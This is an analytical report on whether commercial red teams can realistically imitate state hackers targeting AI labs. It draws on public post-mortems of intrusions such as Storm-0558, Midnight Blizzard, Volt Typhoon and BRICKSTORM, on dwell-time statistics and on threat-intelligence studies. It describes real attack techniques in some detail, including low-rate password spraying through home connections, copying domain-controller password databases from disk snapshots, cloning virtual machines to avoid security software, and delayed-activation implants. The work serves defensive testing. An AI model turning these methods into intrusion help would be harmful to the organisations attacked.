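In May 2023, a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 began forging authentication tokens with a key that Microsoft had created in 2016. The fullest account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, an American panel of officials and private experts that investigated major incidents. The Board links the group to China. Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021, but it was still valid in 2023 because the company had stopped replacing such keys by hand after the process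 caused a large outage.

The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a mistake in how the mail service checked tokens let the group use it to open business and government mailboxes too. The group read mail at 22 organisations and took about 60,000 emails from the US State Department alone. It had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks.

The State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did. On 16 June its analysts saw several alerts from a rule they had written and nicknamed Big Yellow Taxi. The rule flagged unusual mailbox access in a log that Microsoft supplied only with a premium licence. It had raised false alarms before, and the activity could have passed for normal, but the analysts investigated. Microsoft first suspected stolen passwords or infected devices, and took ten days to discover the forged tokens.

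Nobody outside the group knows how it got the key. Microsoft drew up 46 hypotheses, including that the group had a quantum computer that could break the encryption, or that an insider stole the key when Microsoft created it. Microsoft's leading theory is that mistakes let the key leave the protected signing system and the group then reached it through an engineer's account.

The group had used an engineer's account to enter Microsoft's network in 2021. The engineer came from Affirmed Networks, which Microsoft had bought the year before. Microsoft believes the group had compromised the engineer's device before the purchase. Microsoft then issued corporate credentials for use on that device, and the group copied a login token and reused it. A commercial team could do the same from an infected laptop. But Microsoft has no direct evidence that this intrusion led to the theft of the key, which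 was the most important step, so the group could have obtained the key through anything from luck to a major intelligence operation.

The mistake in the mail service was in effect a zero-day. Microsoft guesses that the group found it by trial and error, which would not have required a state's resources.

The American Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) tried to recreate the attack but could not forge a token without the stolen key. Its staff instead generated ordinary tokens and used them to collect email the way the attackers had. A later examination of the attackers' tools confirmed that their steps matched the attackers' in everything after the forgery. CISA also concluded that the attackers could not have avoided leaving entries in the log that the State Department used. A commercial team can run the same kind of partial imitation to find out whether an attack would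 appear in a defender's logs.

A team hired by the State Department would have had no right to attack Microsoft's identity system, since cloud providers limit what their customers may test. Microsoft could have authorised far more. For example, it could have given testers a consumer key made for the exercise and asked them to find out what it opened. This could have exposed the mistake without anyone stealing a key.

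The Board concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred", partly because other cloud companies had protections that Microsoft lacked. Google had rebuilt its login system after Aurora. It now records most tokens in a database when it issues them, so a forged token has no matching record even if its signature is valid. Google's analysts linked Storm-0558 to the group behind Aurora, which had studied where companies kept their login code and keys. Microsoft therefore had about 13 years' warning of this kind of attack. It had also run red teams against its own cloud for much of that time, so having red teams does not guarantee that a company asks them to test the right things.

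### Midnight Blizzard and the old test account

Microsoft's next major intruder used much simpler methods. Midnight Blizzard is the company's name for the SVR group that had attacked SolarWinds. In its guide for other defenders, Microsoft (2024) described the intrusion as follows:

1. The group tried a few likely passwords on a small number of accounts. It made few attempts and sent them through home internet connections, so that they would not trigger an alarm or lock the accounts. One password worked, on an old test account that did not ask for a second proof of identity.
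2. Through this account the group took over an old test application that had elevated access to Microsoft's corporate systems.
3. It created more applications, and a new user account to approve their access.
4. It used the old application to give the new ones permission to read mailboxes.

Midnight Blizzard read the emails of Microsoft's senior leaders and of staff in its security and legal departments. At first it was looking for what Microsoft knew about the group. The attack began in late November 2023, and Microsoft's security team detected it on 12 January 2024. Investigators traced the attack using the logs of a service that gives programs access to mailboxes, helped by what they already knew about the group's habits.

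No step of the attack needed a zero-day. In its first announcement, Microsoft (2024) wrote that the attack did not result from a vulnerability in its products, though it still cited the danger of "well-resourced" state attackers. A competent commercial team could have guessed the password and found the application. It could also have hidden behind rented home internet connections, but a careful client might forbid this because some providers use people's devices without their knowledge.

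Microsoft owned the test account and could have authorised an attack on it, but probably nobody would have thought to. A client that gives testers a list of important systems will probably leave off a forgotten test account, so a red team has a better chance of finding one if it is allowed to attack anything the company owns.

The state group's advantage over a commercial team appeared after Microsoft had discovered the attack. In March, Microsoft (2024) reported that the group was using passwords and other secrets from the stolen mail and had reached some source code and internal systems. The group had also increased some of its password guessing as much as tenfold from January to February. A commercial team would normally have stopped after showing that it could open the chief lawyer's mailbox, and a sensible contract would have forbidden it to read the contents. The client would then have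 missed the secrets in the mail. To include them in the test, the client could have had its own staff search the same mailboxes for passwords and given the testers any that still worked.

### The long stay at F5

F5 makes BIG-IP, a family of products that direct and filter network traffic for large organisations. The company discovered intruders on 9 August 2025 and disclosed the breach on 15 October, according to SiliconANGLE's *F5 says nation-state actor breached internal systems, stole BIG-IP development files* (2025). The US Justice Department had asked for the delay, according to Field Effect (2025).

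The intruders took part of the source code for F5's BIG-IP, information about flaws that F5 was still fixing, and technical details of some customers' systems. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler says that investigators attributed the intrusion to a China-based espionage group and that outside reviewers found no sign of tampering with the software. The group had access for more than 12 months, according to BeyondMachines' *F5 Networks reports major Nation-State Breach*.

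F5's public notices did not explain how the group got in or how F5 noticed the breach. Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed people, that the group had entered in late 2023 through F5's own software, which staff had left vulnerable and exposed to the internet. If that is right, a commercial team might have got in the same way. It would have had more difficulty staying for a year, because of the cost and the need to avoid discovery by a security company for that long.

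The stolen flaw records could have added to the group's stock of zero-days. Computer Weekly (2025) reported that 85 percent of Fortune 500 companies have F5 products in their networks, and Unit 42's *Threat Brief* (2025) counted more than 600,000 hosts behind BIG-IP systems exposed to the internet. A red team that reached the same records would have to leave them in place. F5 would learn that they could be stolen, and an AI lab that used BIG-IP would be no less safe.

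### What a commercial team could have repeated

The table shows estimates of how far a strong commercial team could have matched each group if the victim had hired it for a few months and given it no special help. These estimates are inferred from the public accounts.

| Intrusion | Skill | Tools | Access | Time | Permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora at Google | Yes | Only with a browser exploit | Yes | Probably | Yes, except for activists' mail |
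| SolarWinds, as a route to FireEye | Probably | Yes | No, it led through a supplier | No | No, the supplier had not agreed |
| Triangulation at Kaspersky | Only a few firms | No | Unclear, because of the chip feature | No | Company phones only |
| Storm-0558 at Microsoft | Yes, apart from the key theft | Unclear | Not without the key | Unclear | Only from Microsoft, not its customers |
| Midnight Blizzard at Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, until discovery | Mostly, but not to read all the mail |
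| F5 | Probably | Unclear | Unclear | No | Yes, but not to keep the flaw records |

Midnight Blizzard's first break-in is the only one that such a team could clearly have repeated from start to finish. Lack of skill is seldom the obstacle, so a longer contract or more help from the client would change more in this table than hiring former intelligence operators. Testers could attempt the later steps of most of these attacks if they started with an infected laptop, a signing key made for the test or a harmless backdoor in a supplier's product.

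In the four cases where the method of detection is public, the defenders also caught the attackers during those later steps. FireEye's staff saw an extra phone, the State Department's analysts saw unusual access to mailboxes, Kaspersky noticed strange traffic, and Microsoft traced Midnight Blizzard through its mail logs. None of them started by recognising the exploit or stolen key that had let the attackers in. A lab can therefore use a team without zero-days to test much of its ability to detect a state unit, if the team leaves the same kind of traces. The lab learns less from such a test about whether it could keep a state unit out.

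### What post-mortems leave out

Post-mortems cover only detected intrusions, and careful attackers are harder to detect. Suppose that a state runs 80 operations with ordinary methods and 20 with rare ones, and that defenders detect 30 percent of the ordinary operations and 5 percent of the rare ones. Ordinary methods would then account for 24 of the 25 known cases, or 96 percent, although the state used them in only 80 percent of its operations. The Storm-0558 case suggests that this problem is real. Microsoft told the Board that the group had previously used better-hidden networks, and that an earlier disruption had forced it onto ones that were easier to identify.

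Publicity may distort the record in the other direction. A security company that catches a remarkable iPhone attack can publicize it to show its researchers' skill, while a company that lost data through a weak password has good reason to keep quiet unless the law requires disclosure. Victims also tend to describe their attackers as formidable. Google, FireEye and F5 all used the words "highly sophisticated", so the phrase is of little use for comparing attackers.

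The reported dates of a breach can be wrong because older logs have been deleted. Microsoft based its published start date for Storm-0558's attack on logs that it normally kept for 30 days, and the Board heard that the intrusion might have begun earlier. Microsoft first told the US Commerce Department that its data had been taken on 21 June, but logs later showed that the group had access from 6 June. The department could not check the date itself because it was not paying for the detailed log at the time.

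First accounts can also be wrong about what the attackers reached or how they reached it. In January 2024 Microsoft had no evidence that Midnight Blizzard had accessed source code, but by March it did. Its error about the 2016 key was more serious. In September 2023 the company wrote that whoever stole the key had most probably taken it from a crash dump, a copy of a computer's memory saved when a program fails. It soon realised that it had found no crash dump containing the key, but it did not correct the post until March 2024, after repeated questions from the Board. A red team that had based a test on the first version would have imitated a method that the attackers may never have used.

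An official inquiry can press a company for answers that outside readers cannot get. The Board interviewed 20 organisations and put follow-up questions to Microsoft, and much of what the public knows about the State Department's alert and CISA's attempted reconstruction comes from its work. No comparable public inquiry has examined the F5 intrusion. In January 2025 the US government dismissed the Board's members, who were then investigating Salt Typhoon.

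## Incident statistics on techniques and length of stay

Six breaches are too few to show how states usually work. Incident statistics and government advisories cover many more. They also provide evidence on an old dispute about whether states succeed mainly through rare tools, such as zero-days, or through patient use of ordinary ones. Commercial testers already know the ordinary methods, so the answer affects how closely they can imitate a state.

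### The NSA's advice to defenders

At a security conference in January 2016, Joyce, the head of the NSA's hacking unit, TAO, made the case for patience and explained how network owners could frustrate units like TAO (Joyce, 2016, *Disrupting Nation State Hackers*). Joyce said there are "so many more vectors that are easier, less risky" than the zero-days many people think states depend on, according to Government Technology's *NSA's 'Hacker in Chief' Offers Cyberprotection Advice*.

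Joyce put much of TAO's success down to studying its targets. The Register (2016) reported that in many cases TAO staff "know networks better than the people who designed and run them". According to Fortune (2016), Joyce also warned defenders not to assume that any weakness was too small to exploit. A remote connection that a company opens for a supplier over one weekend might be enough for an attacker who is already watching.

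Few people were better placed to know than Joyce, but the NSA also had reason to play down its zero-days, at least one of which appeared in the Shadow Brokers leak seven months after his talk. The leak is consistent with the talk, since Joyce said only that other routes were often better.

### Known flaws and stolen passwords

Government lists of exploited flaws mostly support Joyce. In NSA's *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (2025), agencies from 13 countries write that the intruders known as Salt Typhoon have had "considerable success" with publicly known flaws. The agencies had not seen the group use a zero-day. They list five flaws, one from 2018, in equipment from Cisco, Ivanti and Palo Alto Networks. A red team could use the same flaws against any client that had not installed the fixes.

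Lists of commonly exploited flaws can hide some zero-day use, because a zero-day becomes a known flaw once defenders catch it. In November 2024, the cyber agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand published the 15 flaws that attackers had exploited most often in 2023. Attackers first exploited most of them as zero-days. The list covers criminals as well as states, so it does not show what states prefer.

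Cisco's threat research team, Talos, found that Salt Typhoon used even simpler methods. In all but one of the cases Talos investigated, the group got into Cisco devices with stolen logins, and in the other it probably used the 2018 flaw. Talos found no evidence that the group had used newer Cisco flaws, two of which the agencies later put on their list. Cisco has an interest in blaming passwords instead of its products, but the two investigations may also have covered different victims.

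Neither investigation found a zero-day, but both left part of the group's initial access unexplained. The agencies call its entry methods a "critical information gap", and Cisco Talos did not know how the group got some of the first passwords.

Once inside, Salt Typhoon copied the devices' configuration files, which often contained weakly protected passwords, and moved on to other equipment. It wrote one tool to capture traffic through a chain of hacked devices and erase logs along the way. In one case it kept access for more than three years.

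### Volt Typhoon's five years

Another Chinese state group, Volt Typhoon, stayed even longer. The American agencies behind CISA's *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (2024) found signs that it had kept access to some networks for "at least five years". Its victims were mainly communications, energy, transport and water organisations. It usually entered through a flaw in a device connected to the internet, then worked as follows:

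1. It obtained an administrator's password, sometimes from the hacked device itself.
2. It used the password to log in to a domain controller, the server that checks the passwords of everyone on the network.
3. Windows locks the password database while the server is running, so the group used a built-in Windows tool to take a snapshot of the disk and copied the database from that.
4. It probably cracked the scrambled passwords on its own computers, where the victim could not see the attempts.

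After that, the group did little except study the network and keep its stolen passwords current. At one victim, it probably copied the database from three domain controllers over four years. It read the login records of particular users, and in some cases it may have avoided using stolen accounts outside working hours. CISA (2024) released the advisory alongside a guide to detecting living-off-the-land techniques.

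Commercial testers are familiar with all four steps. The agencies also describe Volt Typhoon as skilled at finding and using zero-days, so it probably chose to rely on ordinary tools after entry.

An intruder should find it harder to stay in an AI lab for five years than in the victims' networks, because some of the victims were small organisations with limited security. The agencies also believe that the group was preparing for sabotage in a future crisis, and an intruder that takes almost nothing is harder to notice than one that copies terabytes of weights.

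### BRICKSTORM

The BRICKSTORM intrusions more closely resemble the theft of a model. BRICKSTORM is a backdoor that suspected Chinese groups have installed at American technology companies, software providers and law firms. *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) reports that the intruders went undetected for 393 days on average. In several cases they logged in to internal code repositories with valid passwords and downloaded the contents.

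The intruders preferred machines that cannot run ordinary security software, such as network appliances and the servers that manage virtual machines. In at least two cases they cloned virtual machines that held important passwords. They could read the files on a clone without switching it on, so the security software inside it never started.

The technical work in an intrusion can be quick. CISA's *BRICKSTORM Backdoor* (2025), a report by American and Canadian agencies, describes one victim where the intruders used a web server on 11 April 2024 and copied a password database the same day. On 12 April they entered the internal network, and from there they reached the server that managed the virtual machines. They still had access on 3 September 2025, almost 17 months later. A good commercial team could plausibly have done what these intruders did in the first two days.

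A commercial red team would have had more trouble matching how the intruders responded when a victim investigated. At one organisation that had already begun an investigation, they installed a copy of BRICKSTORM that would not contact them until a date months ahead, by which time most red team contracts would have ended.

At least one of the intrusions began with a zero-day. In many others, Yoder and colleagues could not tell how the intruders had entered because the victims no longer had logs from that time.

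### Why the median is only 14 days

Those stays look unusually long beside the best-known statistic on the subject. Mandiant, a Google subsidiary that investigates breaches, publishes the median dwell time of its cases each year. The *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) gives a median of 14 days for 2025, up from 11 the year before.

| Intrusions | Length of stay | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| All Mandiant investigations in 2025 | 14 days | Median |
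| Espionage cases among them | 122 days | Median |
| BRICKSTORM | 393 days | Average |
| BRICKSTORM at the victim CISA describes | Almost 17 months | One case, minimum |
| Salt Typhoon | More than 3 years | One case |
| Volt Typhoon | At least 5 years | Some of its victims |

The overall median dwell time covers intrusions by both spies and criminals, and criminals often want the victim to know about the intrusion. Ransomware gangs lock a company's files and then demand money, which ends the dwell time. In 44 percent of Mandiant's ransomware cases, the victim learned of the intrusion from the attackers. Of the attacker groups Mandiant observed in 2025, 41 percent sought money and 16 percent engaged in espionage.

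The median also doesn't reflect how long the longest stays are. Half of the cases lasted longer than 14 days, and the median would still be 14 if each of those had lasted ten times as long. A lab that uses this figure to estimate how long state attackers stay could conclude that a two-week test is realistic.

Even the espionage figure of 122 days may be too low, because many companies keep logs for only 90 days. The figure also excludes undetected intrusions.

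### The intrusions nobody finds

Suppose a state breaks into ten networks on the same day. The victims discover five intrusions after 20, 40, 100, 150 and 300 days. They discover two more after three and four years, and never find the last three. A report at the end of the first year would include only the first five, with a median stay of 100 days. The median for all ten is nearly two years.

This is a selection effect, because how cases enter the sample depends on what is being measured. Ablon and Bogart could correct for a similar problem with zero-days because they had a list of still-secret exploits, but nobody outside the attacking state has a list of its undiscovered intrusions.

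Statistics on techniques can miss rare methods for the same reason that post-mortems can, but the missing cases need not involve rare methods. Volt Typhoon, for example, stayed hidden for years with mostly ordinary tools. If the state used stolen passwords in all ten intrusions and was more careful in the last five, the first-year report would look the same as if it had used zero-days in those five. The missing cases therefore do not support either side of the dispute.

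### When a state needs rarer tools

A state that can log in with a stolen password has no reason to risk exposing a zero-day. But if a lab closes the easy routes, the state may decide that the model weights are worth that risk. Joyce's remark may therefore be truer of typical targets than of the best-defended ones.

Known breaches give this argument mixed support. Attackers used four zero-days against the iPhones of Kaspersky's staff, but Russia's SVR got into Microsoft, which spends heavily on security, by guessing the password of a forgotten account.

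Zero-days are also too common to call exotic. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) gives the average time to exploit a flaw as about minus seven days, which means that attacks began, on average, a week before the fix came out. A few flaws that attackers had used secretly for months could produce that average, so it does not show that most attacks involve zero-days. Exploits, old and new, began 32 percent of the intrusions.

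The other main argument is that the many secret state operations RAND's interviewees knew of may have used more advanced methods than the publicly reported ones. This is plausible, because states have used some new kinds of attack years or decades before anyone else discovered them. But an operation that began with a stolen password can also stay secret, and the study does not break the secret operations down by method.

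RAND states that most advanced attackers persist for years before discovery. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the footnote cites Ablon and Bogart, who measured how long zero-days stay secret, not how long intruders stay in networks.

Public evidence suggests that states succeed more through patience than through rare tools. They sometimes use a zero-day to compromise the first device, but they usually move through the rest of the network with stolen passwords and built-in tools. This conclusion is much less certain for the most capable states' top-priority operations, which are the least likely to appear in the evidence.

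### Copying patience in a test

A commercial team can copy most of these techniques within weeks. Mandiant recommends that companies use red teams to measure how long their staff take to detect living off the land, attacks on edge devices and deceptive phone calls. None of these tests requires a zero-day.

Waiting for the lab to make a mistake is much harder for a red team to copy. Suppose that a lab makes serious mistakes at random times, one a year on average, and corrects each within a day. A red team that watches for four weeks has about a 7 percent chance of seeing one, while a state unit that watches for three years has a 95 percent chance. Greater skill would help the red team exploit a mistake, but would not make one happen sooner.

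The lab can make up for some of this by giving the testers its past records, which may show temporary accounts, brief changes to firewall rules and updates that staff installed late. The testers can choose the openings they would have used, and the lab can recreate one for them. They will still miss mistakes that the lab never recorded, which an attacker who knows the network better than its owners would find.

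Testers can imitate a long stay more easily than a long wait, because a silent implant needs little work. They could install a harmless one, leave it inactive until the lab's logs of their entry expire, then start using it. The lab would learn whether its staff notice the renewed activity and can still work out how the testers got in. Matching the average BRICKSTORM stay would take 13 months, but the testers would need to work on only a few of those days.

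## Studies comparing private and government threat intelligence

Testers can imitate a state unit only as far as somebody has described it to them. They rely on threat intelligence, which is information about who attackers are, how they work and what traces they leave. Threat-led tests depend on this intelligence more than other tests, because their scenarios come from it. Private security companies publish most of it. Intelligence agencies also watch foreign hackers, sometimes much more closely, but they keep most of what they learn secret.

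### Two paid feeds compared

The leading private services cost roughly $100,000 to $650,000 a year, and their licences forbid customers to share the data with researchers. Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues (2020) worked around this restriction in *A different cup of TI?* by having one team member become an intern at an organisation that subscribed to two market leaders. The intern analysed the data on site and gave the rest of the team only the overall results.

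The researchers compared indicators of compromise, which are traces such as the internet address of an attacker's server, a domain name or the digital fingerprint of a malicious file. From 2013 to 2018, the two vendors supplied 420,173 indicators and 7,308 reports. Each vendor has its own names for hacking groups, so the researchers used a public list of aliases to find 22 groups that both vendors tracked. On average, only 2.8 percent of the internet addresses listed for a group appeared in both vendors' data, as did 4.0 percent of the domains and 2.5 percent of the file fingerprints. When both vendors listed the same indicator, the slower one was on average more than a month behind, though there were only 44 such cases.

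These figures allow a rough guess at how much the vendors missed. In late 2018, 13 percent of the smaller feed's indicators also appeared in the larger one, and 1.3 percent of the larger feed's appeared in the smaller. If the vendors had found their indicators independently, the larger feed would have contained about 13 percent of all the indicators there were to find, and the two together about 14 percent. Ecologists use much the same method to estimate animal populations from two samples. Bouwman and colleagues did not make this calculation, and the vendors' searches were probably not independent. Vendors with different customers would overlap less than chance predicts, which would make the estimate of their coverage too low. If both mostly caught careless attackers, they would overlap more, and the estimate would be too high.

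A red team needs to know how an attacking group gets in, moves around and hides. It has little use for the address of a server that the group has abandoned. Attackers change their methods much more slowly than they change servers. Two vendors with no addresses in common could still describe the same methods, but Bouwman and colleagues did not compare the methods that vendors described.

Saha (2025), in *Advanced Persistent Threats Attribution*, found that most groups have no distinctive behaviour in the available threat intelligence, so even a good description of methods may not identify one group. A firm that promises to imitate a particular Chinese or Russian group may be selling a test of methods that dozens of groups use. That can still be a good test, but the named group does not justify a higher price.

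Bouwman and colleagues also interviewed 14 security professionals who used paid intelligence, 11 in the Netherlands and three in Japan. They described nine uses. Nearly all used the intelligence to detect attacks on their networks, and about two-thirds used it to understand the threats their organisations faced. Some used it to decide which alarms to investigate first, to hunt for intruders or to train staff. Red teaming was not among the nine uses, but the questions were open-ended, so some interviewees may not have thought of it.

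Most customers cared more about false alarms than about missed attacks, so they liked small, carefully chosen feeds that saved their analysts time. Such feeds suit a team that has to answer every alarm, but they are a poor source of material for a test, because a method missing from the feed may also be missing from the scenario. One bank chose vendors in a better way, by asking four of them about an attacker it had already observed on its own systems. One knew nothing, one was "totally wrong" and two were right. The bank repeated the exercise a few times and kept the two that had been right. A lab could do the same before using a vendor's reports to design a test.

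### Which attacks firms write about

Security companies give away some of their reports to attract customers, which affects what they choose to publish. Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay (2021), in *A tale of two cybers*, collected 629 public reports by security companies and 71 by independent research centres from 2009 to 2018. They expected companies to favour attacks with an unusual technique, a prominent victim or a notorious attacker, and to neglect attacks on charities, journalists and activists, who can rarely afford expensive protection.

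Only 82 of the commercial reports, or 13 percent, discussed an attack on civil society, and 22 made it their main subject. The clearest example of this low coverage is APT28, the security industry's name for the GRU's Unit 26165. In one of its phishing campaigns, 21 percent of the targets belonged to civil society and 24 percent to government. Yet only 15 of 57 commercial reports on the group mentioned civil society targets, and only nine mentioned its simple theft of passwords through deceptive emails. No company reported a separate campaign against Tibetan activists that had cost an estimated $1,000.

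Deibert directs the Citizen Lab, whose reports supplied much of the comparison, and the three researchers acknowledge that independent centres have a bias towards civil society. Data from Bouwman and colleagues also weaken the case against the companies, because civil society was the third most common sector in the paid reports they examined, after government and finance. Companies may describe many attacks on civil society to subscribers but leave them out of the free reports that serve as advertising. A red team that reads only free reports would then have a more distorted view than one with a subscription.

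Security companies like to write about rich, well-known victims such as AI labs, so they are less likely to ignore attacks on a lab itself. But an attacker might first break into the account of a university researcher or a small non-profit that works with the lab, and those attacks are more likely to go unreported. A scenario writer who relies on public reports is also likely to include too many rare exploits and too few fake login pages. Maschmeyer told Cybersecurity Dive that companies, too, should expect public reports to omit "a significant chunk of activity" that threatens them.

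Despite these gaps, private research is the best public source of threat intelligence. *A Case-Control Measurement Study of OSINT Source Effectiveness for Critical Infrastructure Defense* (Emeksiz, Khatiwala et al., 2026) examined 54 attacks between 2010 and 2024 on organisations such as hospitals and energy companies. Leading security companies had published material linked to 77.8 percent of the attacks, while alerts from the US government's computer emergency team covered 27.8 percent.

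Those percentages include reports published after the attack, and the study excludes attacks that no public source had given any sign of by the day they happened. The study also used no paid feeds, so it does not show whether the two vendors' overlap has grown since 2018. Government alerts contain only what agencies decided to publish, which may be a small part of what they knew.

### The Dutch view inside Cozy Bear

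The AIVD, a Dutch intelligence service, once observed a state hacking unit in a way that no private company lawfully could. De Volkskrant's *Dutch agencies provide crucial intel about Russia's interference in US-elections* reports that in the summer of 2014 AIVD hackers broke into a network belonging to Cozy Bear, the SVR group that Microsoft calls Midnight Blizzard. The network was in a university building near Red Square in Moscow. The Dutch also took over a security camera in the corridor, photographed everyone who entered the room and compared the faces with those of known Russian spies.

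That November, they saw the group preparing to attack the US State Department with login details it had collected from several officials. They warned the NSA and, during the 24-hour struggle that followed, told the Americans which servers the Russians were using to control their malware. The defenders cut off one server after another as the Russians tried to reconnect.

The Dutch access lasted between 1 and 2.5 years. De Volkskrant, which relied on six anonymous American and Dutch sources, describes it as partly a "fluke". The AIVD declined to comment, and so did the responsible minister, according to AP. But if the account is right, the AIVD knew about an attack before the victim did and could watch the attackers change their methods during the attack.

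A commercial red team would have learned almost none of this at the time. The AIVD shared its information with allied governments, but American officials then told reporters about the help from a "western ally", which angered the Dutch services and made them more cautious about sharing. Passing the same details to a testing firm would have been riskier for an agency and benefited it less.

### The NSA's list of other hackers

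The files that the Shadow Brokers stole from the NSA included scripts by a team called Territorial Dispute. NSA hackers ran them on computers they had broken into, to check whether another state's hackers were already there. A rival on the same machine might steal the NSA's tools or carelessly attract attention. Depending on what the scripts found, the NSA hackers might have instructions to withdraw or ask for help.

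Researchers at CrySyS Lab in Budapest spent a year matching leaked NSA scripts to known malware. According to The Intercept's *Leaked Files Show How the NSA Tracks Other Countries’ Hackers* (2018), the NSA was tracking at least 45 operations in 2013. It usually needed only two to five indicators for each, while private researchers may collect hundreds for one group. The NSA appears to have known about some of the Dark Hotel group's tools in 2011, about three years before private researchers exposed the group. Kaspersky identified another group mentioned in the leak only years later, according to Packet Storm's *Kaspersky identifies mysterious APT mentioned in 2017 Shadow Brokers leak*.

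The number 45 overstates how many foreign groups the NSA had discovered, because the list included tools made by the United States or its allies, such as Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme. The NSA did not need to detect these tools to know about them. The CrySyS researchers could identify only a handful of the groups with certainty.

Another file in the leak mentioned a program called fast16, with the note "Nothing to see here – carry on". SentinelLABS's *fast16* (2026) identifies it as a 2005 sabotage tool designed to introduce small errors into the results of engineering and physics software. A copy had been in VirusTotal, a malware collection that security companies share, for almost a decade with hardly any detections, so private researchers had the evidence without understanding what it was.

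Fast16 may have been American, according to SecurityWeek's *Pre-Stuxnet Sabotage Malware ‘Fast16’ Linked to US-Iran Cyber Tensions*. A customer interviewed by Bouwman and colleagues had warned that an American vendor would never report on American spying. SentinelLABS belongs to an American company, so its report on Fast16 is a partial counterexample, although it appeared 21 years after the tool was built.

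### What each side can see

| | Private firms | Intelligence agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Main sources | Customers' machines and investigations after breaches | Attackers' systems and communications, and foreign machines the agency has hacked |
| Earliest likely warning | When an attack reaches a customer | Sometimes while the attackers are preparing |
| Common blind spots | Organisations that buy no protection, devices without monitoring | Groups the agency has not penetrated, private networks it may not monitor |
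| Who learns of it | Subscribers first, sometimes the public | Allied governments, and companies if the agency decides to warn them |

Intelligence agencies are closer to some attackers, but they do not find every campaign first. FireEye found the SolarWinds backdoor, which was the work of Cozy Bear, the group that Dutch intelligence had once watched on camera. State Department analysts were the first to notice the Storm-0558 intrusion. Both discoveries came from the victims' side of the attack, where private firms do most of their work.

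The Dutch services also learned about one Russian group from a breach in the Netherlands. They first detected the group, which they named Laundry Bear, in September 2024 after it had stolen data on about 63,000 police officers, according to The Insider's *Dutch intelligence report says Russian hacker group stole data*.

Some other private discoveries are weaker evidence that agencies missed anything. Kaspersky exposed the spying tool Flame in 2012, but CrySyS Lab matched it to entry 16 on the NSA's list. The NSA numbered entries in the order it created them, and it apparently knew about entry 25, Dark Hotel, in 2011. It therefore probably knew about Flame before Kaspersky did and did not want to publicise a suspected Israeli operation.

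Private firms can also learn a great deal from a single victim. In 2014 Kaspersky found malware from at least six advanced groups, including the NSA's, on one machine at a research institute in the Middle East. But both private firms and governments have trouble detecting intruders who target a few valuable organisations and leave few traces. *Investigating the Temporal Dynamics of Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2024) cites this narrow targeting and lack of traces as a reason intelligence providers miss such attacks.

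### What a threat-led test loses

A test based only on private intelligence probably loses little realism in the later stages of an attack, where a competent team can use stolen passwords and built-in tools without knowing which state it is imitating.

Private reports miss more about the start of an attack than about its later stages. They may not describe a method of entry for years, and private firms seldom learn what a state is planning. A firm might report that a Chinese group has attacked other technology companies, but an agency inside that group's network could see that it had begun collecting the logins of a particular lab's engineers, whose accounts the lab would want to test first.

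Hiring former intelligence operators would fill only part of this gap. They know their own service's methods but may know much less about the foreign units a lab is worried about. Former officials told The Intercept that NSA operators who ran the Territorial Dispute scripts did not know what the scripts were looking for. A former American operator's knowledge of a Chinese unit could come largely from reports by private companies, which other testers also read.

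Intelligence agencies release some of what they know. *Russian hackers thought to be behind mass Dutch police data leak* (Dutch News, 2025) reports that the Dutch services published Laundry Bear's methods in May 2025 so that companies could protect their systems. The AIVD and its military counterpart have also warned that Chinese attacks through edge devices will increase. Testers can immediately turn such a warning into a scenario, but attackers can read it too. An agency could help more discreetly by reviewing a lab's draft scenarios and telling it which to prioritize, without explaining why.

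A lab without that help can buy reports from more than one vendor, since a second leading vendor is likely to have seen different attacks. It can also ask its engineers which route to the weights worries them most and have the red team try it, whether or not any known group has used it.

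## Test records and interviews with commercial red teams

The team a lab hires has to carry out the lab's chosen scenario at a price the lab will pay. Interviews with people who sell or run tests give some idea of how realistic a test the lab can get for that price. British and European financial authorities publish rules for demanding tests of banks, and one American agency publishes detailed accounts of its own red team's attacks.

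### What testers say about their market

Prism Infosec approached 294 organisations for the 2025 DSIT study and interviewed 18. It approached 252 of the 294 through CREST, a professional body for security testers, and only two of those offered to take part. The 18 included specialist testing firms, large consultancies and in-house teams at companies such as Santander and Starling Bank.

Testing firms copy real attackers as closely as they can "within commercial costs". One interviewee put a firm's yearly spending on tools, research and training at £750,000 to £1 million. GENIE, the NSA's implant programme, had a budget more than 500 times as large in 2013. Most firms research only what their clients ask for, so they may neglect a product that only one important target uses.

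Price competition is strongest for basic penetration tests. One interviewee said that buyers "don't necessarily know what good looks like". Another said that a low price buys little more than an automated scan "with a different badge on it". A few interviewees described firms that win red-team contracts they lack the staff for and then pass the work to specialists.

A lab should ask who will do the work. When the interviewees hire testers, they look for published research, newly discovered flaws and home-made tools, and they trust recommendations from people they know. They want experienced red-team staff to have at least six years in the industry. They value certificates mainly for tests that regulators require.

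Several interviewees saw the market moving from one-off tests towards continuous testing, although the cost has slowed the change. Continuous testing could bring private teams closer to state units in how long they can wait for a mistake. If a lab makes an average of one brief but serious mistake a year, a team that watches all year has a 63 percent chance of seeing at least one, compared with about 7 percent for a four-week test.

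Prism Infosec acknowledged that its sample was too small to represent the market. It had about three months for the project and could not find any hackers-for-hire to interview. The published findings are anonymous summaries, so readers cannot tell whether a complaint about cheap rivals came from a firm that was losing business to them. The interviewees' doubts about AI, which date from early 2025, are the most outdated part of the study.

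### Weaker tools for Linux and macOS

Interviewees agreed that research into attacking Linux, macOS and mobile phones lags far behind research into attacking Windows, mostly because few clients ask for it. This is a bigger problem for an AI lab than for a typical bank, because nearly all large computing clusters run Linux and many software engineers work on Macs. Nvidia supplies its own AI servers with a version of Linux. The mix of operating systems differs between labs, but a lab can easily check its own list of machines.

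On a Windows office network, testers often aim for the password database on the domain controller. On a training cluster, they would more likely need the keys that engineers use to log in to Linux servers, or control of the software that assigns jobs to machines. A team with an excellent record at banks may have attacked a cluster this way only a few times.

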